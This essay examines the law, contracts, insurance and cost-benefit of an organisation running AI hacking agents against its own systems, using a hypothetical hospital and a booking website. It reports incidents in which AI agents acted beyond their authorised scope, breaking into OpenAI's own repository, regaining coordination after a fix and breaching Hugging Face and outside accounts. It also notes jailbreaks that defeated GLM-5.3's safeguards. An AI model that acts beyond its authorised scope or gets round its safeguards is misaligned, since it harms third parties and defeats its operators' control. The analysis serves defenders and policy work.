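In 2019 the body that runs Iowa's state courts hired Coalfire, a security company, to test its defences, including whether testers could get into court buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire testers entered the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorisation. The first deputies phoned the contacts named in the letter and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived and had the testers arrested, saying the courthouse belonged to the county and the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

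The two testers spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the testers $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The right to use a building doesn't include the right to let strangers break in, but state officials probably assumed they could authorise the test because the state's courts used the building every day. The state and Coalfire also disagreed about what the paperwork allowed. State officials said they had never meant to approve a forced entry at night.

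The human testers could at least stop and show a letter of authorisation. If the hospital's agent strayed into the records supplier's system, the supplier's staff would see only an intruder. The hospital could label the agent's traffic with its own name and a phone number. A criminal could copy that label, so the staff would still need to call the number to check, but they would know whom to ask.

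### Four permissions

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is authorised if the person gaining it is entitled to control access of that kind, or has the consent of someone who is. The hospital controls access to its booking website, so it can authorise a test there. It also owns its pumps and can attack a spare one, although the manufacturer holds the rights in the software and the licence may forbid customers to reverse-engineer it. Inside the hospital, an IT manager's signature is probably not enough for a test that could affect the wards. The law firm Vorys recommends that boards have an approval process for tests of highly capable AI and a procedure for reporting anything unusual.

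**The host.** Many organisations rent the computers their systems run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud hosts, have for years let customers attack most of the systems they rent without asking first, as long as the test doesn't touch anyone else's. Amazon bans floods of traffic and requires an application for some simulated attacks. Microsoft bans automated tests that generate heavy traffic, which could rule out eight sub-agents working at once. The hosts wrote these policies with human testers and scanners in mind and can change them at any time, so the hospital should read the current version in the week of the test.

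A small web host may forbid all testing because it keeps many customers' sites on one machine. The hospital's website could well be on such a host, under a contract that the local firm signed. The firm would then have to ask the host for permission, and the hospital should see the answer in writing.

**Suppliers and others who share the system.** XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* points out that an organisation may own an application but not every outside service an agent can reach from it. XBOW, which sells AI penetration tests, advises customers to identify these services and confirm permission before the test begins. For the booking website, the services belong to the payment company and the records supplier. The records supplier could agree to a test of its own servers, but its contracts with the other forty hospitals may require it to tell them or ask them first.

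Testers can't always know beforehand which companies an agent will reach. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the agent that reached Hugging Face also got into accounts on four outside services, using one as a relay and another to store data. OpenAI could not have asked those account holders for permission because nobody knew the agent would go there, so only limits on the agent's network access can protect people like them.

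A hospital that wants a model with fewer cyber safeguards needs approval from **the model's developer**. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, which lifts certain safeguards for vulnerability research, penetration testing and red teaming. When OpenAI opened its equivalent in February 2026, individuals had to verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid testing without the owner's authorisation. So the developer's approval depends on the other permissions and can't replace them. If the hospital hires a testing firm that holds the access itself, it should ask whether that access covers work for clients.

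It is worth applying early for trusted access to leading AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use such models to analyse the attack on its systems, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so its team had to use a model it ran on its own computers. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted-access programme only afterwards, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

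But the hospital shouldn't apply for more access than it needs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it disclosed in July. An organisation that gets the safeguards lifted removes one protection against its agent attacking an outsider, and creates a record showing that it did so on purpose.

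| Target | Owner | Host | Suppliers and others sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking website | Hospital | Web or cloud host, perhaps through the local firm | Payment company and records supplier, unless the hospital excludes and blocks both |
| Spare pump on a bench | Hospital | None | Manufacturer, if the licence restricts testing |
| Records system | Supplier | The supplier's host, if it has one | The other forty hospitals, through the supplier |

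The hospital needs the developer's approval in all three cases if it uses a model with reduced safeguards. For the records system, it can't grant any of the permissions itself.

### What the hacking laws require

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its broadest offence is to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that this was not an offence under the Act, whatever his motive, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

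The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy is enough to put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier. The hospital could face this question. Suppose its staff have accounts on the records system, their contract allows them to see only the hospital's own patients, and the supplier has forgotten to block the rest. If the agent uses one of those accounts to open another hospital's records, the search breaches the contract but bypasses no technical barrier. No one can be sure whether that would exceed authorised access.

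In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to improve security. A self-test that stays in scope doesn't need this protection because the owner has authorised it. If an agent strays out of scope, the owner might want to rely on the policy, but would have trouble showing that a test without network limits was designed to avoid harm. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who brought the charges in Iowa, or prevent private lawsuits.

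In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution has to prove both the intent and the knowledge. Good motives are no defence, and researchers have campaigned for years to change that. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to write a defence into law, in a speech quoted by Computer Weekly. In May 2026 the government announced that it would include the reform in its National Security Bill.

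The details disappointed most of the people who had asked for the defence. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the plan in May covered only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, would qualify, and they would have to do the testing in person. The government had not addressed whether work by an AI agent would count. That defence would not protect a hospital whose agent had broken into a supplier's server, because a break-in goes well beyond scanning.

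In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the larger financial firms that regulators select to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. A bank can't authorise an attack on its software supplier, so DORA requires firms' contracts for important services to oblige the supplier to take part in these tests. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can arrange one joint test with the supplier. Outside testers must carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence.

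The hospital could copy all of this. At the next renewal, the 41 hospitals could jointly ask for a clause that commits the records supplier to a shared test on a replica every year or two, on dates the supplier chooses. Together they might have the bargaining power to get it, which no single hospital has.

### When the agent breaks in by itself

Suppose the hospital's agent enters the records supplier's system despite all these permissions. No member of staff told it to, and the rules of engagement forbade it. A person who knowingly did the same would be committing a crime. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that an agent may simply have pursued its goal by methods outside its authorised scope. Prosecutors would still have to prove what some person intended or knew.

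Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for liability at a Senate hearing in September. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face incident would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison has some legal force because US courts can treat an employee's intent as the company's own if the employee acted within the job and partly for the company's benefit. But no court has extended that rule to software. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with experience of hacking cases, argues that an agent can't be treated as a person to establish intent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's interviews.

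Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policy on researchers, said he would not turn to a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as the law stands. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him and the department's manual, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know, and that nobody can after the third or fourth incident.

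Kajunju's argument seems stronger as a warning about civil claims than as a reading of the criminal law. A hospital that has read about the 2026 incidents knows that agents sometimes stray, but that does not mean it knows, at the time, that its own agent is inside the supplier's server.

The law firm Ballard Spahr has set out a theory that doesn't depend on such knowledge. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a CFAA offence that covers recklessly caused damage, and suggest it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the offence still requires intentional access without authorisation.

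Cohen and colleagues' main precedent has the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of the student who released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers. The damage was accidental, but the student had written the program to enter computers he had no right to use. The hospital, by contrast, would have told its agent to stay out of such computers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

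Suppose the person watching the test sees at 2.10 that the agent is inside the supplier's server and lets it continue until 2.40 to see how far it gets. The hospital would then find it much harder to deny intent in either country, because a member of staff knew for thirty minutes that the access was unauthorised. So the watcher's instructions should be to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

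This creates a poor incentive, since an owner who never watches the agent never learns anything incriminating. But not watching would hurt the owner badly in a civil case, where the question is whether it took reasonable care. UK law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, observes that the 1990 Act leaves open whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real harm.

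Prosecutors may well test the theories soon. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order affects which cases the Justice Department pursues, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in the autumn that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer that had failed to build in reasonable safeguards would be liable if it should have known the agent could hack. The hospital would be an operator,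 and so harder to convict than a developer, unless a court decided that building its own scaffold made it a developer as well. Hawley's position is at odds with much of the Republican party and with the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes, so the bill may not pass.

### Claims for damages and suits by the state

A civil claim is the more realistic danger for an owner. The records supplier would probably sue for negligence, and would have to show that the hospital failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports, from interviews with lawyers, that each published incident makes such a claim easier to prove. A hospital that runs an offensive agent in December 2026 would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, so its defence would be the precautions it took. But US and English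 courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and a break-in may cause no other kind.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). This is an argument about negligence, because it blames the owner for not locking the cage. But in the US and England, a tiger's keeper is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. No court has decided whether to treat an offensive agent like a tiger or like a lorry, whose owner is usually liable only if somebody was careless.

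The CFAA also allows private suits, usually if the victim has lost at least $5,000 or if the intrusion could have affected somebody's medical care. An overload at the records supplier would easily meet the second condition. But the supplier would first have to prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent. The Act also excludes claims over negligently designed software, which would help a model's developer more than a hospital that used the model.

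Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the rule covers users, it would apply to a Californian hospital that had only rented the agent. The hospital could still argue that it hadn't caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier was partly to blame.

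A court may soon have to apply that section. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Its complaint relies on section 1714.46 and California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The non-profit wants a court order against further break-ins but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

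The case could fail without settling anything about agents, because the plaintiff wasn't the victim. To show an injury of its own, the non-profit says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident instead of doing other work. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he doesn't want to sue. He does think companies should be held accountable.

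California's attorney general brought a broader case on 16 November, after a formal investigation and a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

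The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A hospital should expect its own written rules to be used against it in the same way. If its rules of engagement promise that somebody will watch the agent at all times, and the watcher goes home at midnight, the supplier's lawyers will quote that promise. The hospital is safer promising a modest precaution and keeping to it.

The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over potential harm to consumers. These inquiries have focused on developers, and there seems to be no public case of a regulator pursuing an ordinary organisation for testing its own systems. It makes sense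 to start with developers because they run far more capable models at far larger scale, but a hospital shouldn't assume that users are exempt.

### Contracts and insurance

The hospital could lose money under its contracts even if no court finds negligence. If the agent enters the records system, the hospital may breach a clause forbidding tests, and the supplier could claim damages or end the service. The host could suspend the website's account, and the model's developer could withdraw access. None of these companies would have to prove intent.

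If a testing firm runs the agent, its contract with the hospital decides which of them pays first. XBOW advises that the *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's losses, should deal with out-of-scope activity, harm to third parties, exposed data and failures of the safety controls. The hospital should also check whether the contract caps the firm's liability, since a firm that charges £5,000 for a test will often limit its liability to about that much. An outage at 41 hospitals would cost far more, and the supplier could still sue the hospital for the rest.

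An agent that keeps testing also needs fresh permission from time to time. XBOW suggests stating which repairs the agent may retest automatically and when a newly discovered route needs new authorisation. If the local firm moves the website to another host in March, the old host's permission from January does not cover testing on the new host.

Insurance may not cover a test that goes wrong. Vorys warns that cyber, professional liability and directors' policies could all have gaps for incidents that an AI system causes. The hospital should describe the planned test to its insurer and get written confirmation that its policies cover harm to outsiders. A refusal would also be useful because it would show how the insurer rates the risk.

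Cohen and colleagues advise recording every decision about safeguards before the test, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of the people who approved them. They think this record would be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It would also help against a claim of negligence if the measures were good. But a record showing that managers knew about an open connection and approved it would help the other side's case.

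### Patients' data

Data protection law applies even if the agent stays within its scope, and intent hardly matters. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, the hospital is responsible for its patients' data, and anyone who handles the data on its behalf needs a written contract. That includes the testing firm and, if the agent opens a real record, the developer whose computers process the text. US health privacy law requires a similar agreement. Without one, an agent that opens a single appointment to prove a flaw on the live website may cause an unlawful disclosure.

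The hospital must report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agent strayed into the records system, the supplier would have to tell each of the 41 hospitals whose data was exposed, and each would have to decide whether to report, including the 40 that had never heard of the test.

Decisions about whom to notify of a breach, and when, often depend on who the intruder was. A patient is at much less risk if a hospital's own test agent opened their record, and the hospital has since deleted the agent's copy, than if a criminal has it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* argues that the attacker's identity matters, citing Hugging Face, which logged more than 17,000 events but could not establish which model was attacking it.

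### The first day

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, and Delangue then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reasonably treated a laboratory's test as a crime. The hospital should assume that its supplier would also report an intrusion to the police, and should call the supplier before that happens.

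The other institutions acted faster once they knew. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and cut off all its users' access to the models on the day it discovered the attacks, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Anthropic notified the affected organisations within days of starting its review, but some learned of the intrusions only months after the earliest one.

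The hospital should be able to tell the supplier the times, the addresses the agent used and what it opened. Lowenstein Sandler points out that when an autonomous system causes harm, the party that ran it may hold the main evidence. If the agent has strayed, the hospital must therefore keep the session logs it would otherwise destroy after the repairs. Destroying them could look like a cover-up, and the supplier might need them to work out which records were exposed.

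A frank call gives the supplier evidence for a claim, and the hospital's lawyers may object to it for that reason. OpenAI's disclosure didn't prevent two lawsuits in California. But the supplier will probably trace the traffic anyway, and in the Hugging Face case the victim itself hasn't sued. Staying silent would also leave the other forty hospitals unable to meet their own deadlines.

Suppliers can owe the same duty to their customers. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that organisations check whether their contracts with model providers and testing vendors require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's environment and reach their own. The records supplier may be planning to run its own agent, and the hospital would want a call that night if the agent followed the connection back to the booking website.

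## Must defenders go first because attackers have the same agents?

If the records supplier did run its own agent, it would probably explain that criminals have such agents too, so it had better find its flaws before they do. OpenAI (2026) argued the same in July, in the statement admitting that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It wrote that capable models need to help security teams "find weaknesses before attackers do". Anthropic gave a similar reason for Project Glasswing. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to adapt in time. Both companies sell the models that defenders would use, but the argument could still be right. It has four premises:

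1. Attackers have agents comparable to the defenders' agents, or soon will.
2. A self-test finds the flaws that attackers would use.
3. The owner repairs those flaws before an attacker uses them.
4. The test removes more risk than it adds.

A hospital that believes criminals have excellent agents can still have good reason not to run one on its own systems if it fixes vulnerabilities slowly or if the test is dangerous.

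### What attackers can already use

Criminals can't easily get the strongest commercial models without safeguards, but anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of the defenders' lead. Epoch AI combines cybersecurity tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on this index. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail by six to seven months. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

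AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may have changed again since October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Chinese open-weight model, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, but it used general benchmarks rather than hacking tests.

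Most organisations get a shorter lead than these figures suggest, because their lead starts only when they get access. Glasswing's first partners received Mythos Preview in April. Business customers outside the project could not have Mythos 5 scan their code until August, the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Those customers had a stronger model than the criminals did, but they did not have a lead of several months.

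Open-weight models are also cheap. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can try many times. These networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how such models would do against an alert security team.

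In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived, and that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so "as capable" is a slight overstatement. Still, if Anthropic's June forecast was wrong, it seems to have overestimated how much time defenders had.

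Recent attacks support the premise too. In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of which breached the victims' systems, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of those four victims ran critical infrastructure, though the agency reported no major disruption. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google believes was fully automated, aimed at French media, entertainment and education websites. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News'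 *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

Most reported attacks still have a person in charge. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. AI ran the attack by itself in 25 of the 289. The tracker includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and its data end just before the Swiss and Italian reports.

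Defenders have supplied some of the attackers' tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on attack software originally designed for red teaming. A company that publishes its testing agent helps some attackers, but running an agent privately, as a hospital might, harms nobody else.

### Would the two agents find the same flaws?

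A test protects the hospital only against attackers who would have used the flaws the test finds. The ten professionals who searched the university's network mostly reported different flaws. If a criminal is like an eleventh tester, most of the flaws the criminal would find will remain after the hospital repairs those its own agent found.

The overlap is probably greater than that, because attackers who use agents seem to go for familiar weaknesses. The NCSC wrote in November that none of the weaknesses they exploit are "new or novel". These include passwords left in shared code, badly configured systems and missing or default logins. A competent self-test should find many of them.

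Agents may also resemble each other more than people do, since many run on the same few models. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that someone who finds a bug can no longer assume nobody else has found it. The hospital could find more of the bugs that criminals would find by testing with the models they use. Michael Dalton, of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in August that defenders should experiment with both frontier and open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An open-weight model may miss flaws that a stronger one would find, but a criminal using the same model would probably miss many of them too.

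But if criminals mostly use familiar flaws, the hospital can stop many of them without an offensive agent, by installing patches, closing old accounts and running its scanner. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks target known flaws that companies haven't patched. In the operation that Google described, the attackers' system targeted flaws that software makers had just fixed. The defence was to install those fixes quickly, and an agent reading the booking website's code would not have helped.

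The strongest models may not be necessary either. Researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article also reports the security company Aisle's claim that its own agents beat Mythos in several tests, which a buyer should treat as advertising until somebody else repeats the tests.

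Overlap also helps less when a system has many ways in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose the website has ten serious flaws and the hospital repairs three. If an attacker has a 2% chance of noticing each flaw, the repairs lower the chance of a break-in from 18% to 13%, a cut of more than a quarter. If the attacker has a 20% chance of noticing each one, they lower it from 89% to 79%, a cut of about 12%. The better the attackers' agents get, the smaller the share of the risk the hospital removes by repairing only a few flaws.

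### The race to the repair

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they also fix it before attackers exploit it. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Agents have also made building exploits much faster. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working exploits from each set. The slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours.

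*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports similar results with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Mozilla publishes its fixes for Firefox before they reach users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in under two days and for about $1,000 each. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on set-up and preliminary testing, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. They also spent about $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome and failed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

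The hospital's chances depend on whose software has the flaw. If the flaw is in its booking website, the hospital can beat attackers by acting quickly, because only one copy of the site exists. Once the developer fixes it, no slower organisation is left running the old version.

Shared software is different, because one organisation's successful search can expose another. When an agent finds a flaw in a browser and the maker publishes a fix, attackers study the fix to learn about the flaw, which puts every ward that hasn't updated in more danger. The hospital can't always update at once, since IT staff often have to test a patch first and many patches need downtime. As others search for flaws more, the hospital needs to patch more promptly, even if it never runs an agent itself.

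A hospital whose website depends on one developer at an outside firm may also have trouble finding people to do the repairs. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical flaws made public in October, which people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were strained. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but for such a hospital it could delay a repair by a month.

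### Who wants defenders to go first

Hugging Face has complained that defenders can't always get the models they need. Commercial providers' safety filters blocked its investigation of the July intrusion because the attacker's log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

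Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this is not a case against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Delangue, the chief executive, went further and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants advanced cyber-defence tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams. Hugging Face's business is sharing models and Z.ai makes them, so both gain if defenders take this advice.

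The blocked investigation is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it does little to support self-tests. Hugging Face's team was reading a log, which can't crash a server or break into a supplier. The hospital could keep a model ready to read logs without ever running an offensive agent.

Government agencies, which have no model to sell, are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, but it advises starting with lower-risk uses and widening an agent's autonomy only as confidence grows. The NCSC keeps returning to the basics. *Cyber chief*, an NCSC publication, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though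 they can still do much with it. One reason is surely that a criminal loses nothing if an agent crashes a hospital's booking website, but the hospital loses its bookings.

The agency thinks AI matters as well as the basics. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency disagrees with the AI companies mostly about what an organisation should do first.

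### Does the test remove more risk than it adds?

Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into one of the company's own systems, a file repository that supported the tests, its researchers told the August conference. OpenAI discovered the problem in early July, when the agents overloaded the repository and caused an outage. It repaired the flaw they had been using and resumed work. Two days later the agents were coordinating again by a different route, and they went on to breach Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities with safeguards reduced, not testing its own defenses. But a hospital is unlikely to contain an agent better than OpenAI did, so it should take the risk of an accident seriously.

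A rough calculation using only invented figures shows how likely an accident can be before the test stops being worthwhile. The hospital has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that costs $10 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. The test finds 30% of the relevant flaws, and the hospital repairs half of those in time.

Benefit = 5% × $10 million × 30% × 50% = $75,000

The test costs $40,000, including the staff who watch it and check the findings, which leaves $35,000. If an accident would cost $1 million, the test saves money on average only if the chance of an accident is below 3.5%. Accidents include any harm the test might cause, such as a leak of the findings or a break-in at the records supplier.

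The share of flaws repaired in time changes the answer a great deal:

| Found flaws repaired in time | Benefit | Left after costs | Test pays if the chance of an accident is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $37,500 | −$2,500 | Never pays |
| 50% | $75,000 | $35,000 | 3.5% |
| 75% | $112,500 | $72,500 | 7.25% |
| 100% | $150,000 | $110,000 | 11% |

Below about 27%, the test loses money even if nothing goes wrong. Since the figures multiply, doubling the share of flaws found would help as much as doubling the share repaired. But the hospital can book the developer's time before the test starts more easily than it can make an agent twice as good. A cheaper test helps much less, since halving the cost to $20,000 raises the limit only from 3.5% to 5.5%.

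Attackers' access to the same agents affects two of these figures in opposite directions. If better agents double the yearly chance of a break-in to 10%, the benefit of the test doubles too. But if faster attackers also halve the share of flaws that the hospital repairs in time, from 50% to 25%, the benefit falls back to $75,000. The attackers' progress is therefore at least as good a reason to speed up repairs as to run more tests.

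Nobody can yet show that an agent on a live system has an accident rate below 3.5% per test. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 85 tests in a row without an accident. The university trial had only five, and there seems to be no published record that long. A $1 million accident seems much less likely on a properly isolated replica, so the limit matters less there.

The calculation assumes that repairing 15% of the relevant flaws (half of 30%) removes 15% of the risk, which is too optimistic when a capable attacker has many ways in. The result is also sensitive to the 5% chance of a loss. A hospital with a 2% chance of such a loss would expect to save $30,000 from a test that costs $40,000.

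The hospital can also use the 15% to compare the test with basic security work. If spending the same $40,000 on faster patching and closing old accounts would cut its yearly risk by more than 15%, it should do that first. An organisation that has neglected these basics could probably cut its risk that much, but one that has kept up with them has less to gain from them, so a self-test looks better for it.

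Testing can also be worth its total cost when one part of it isn't. Suppose $15,000 of the $40,000 pays for an agent to read the website's code, which finds 20% of the relevant flaws, and the other $25,000 pays for a live test that finds a further 10%. If half the flaws are repaired in time, the code reading brings a benefit of $50,000 and the live test brings $25,000. The live test only breaks even, so any chance of an accident makes it a loss.
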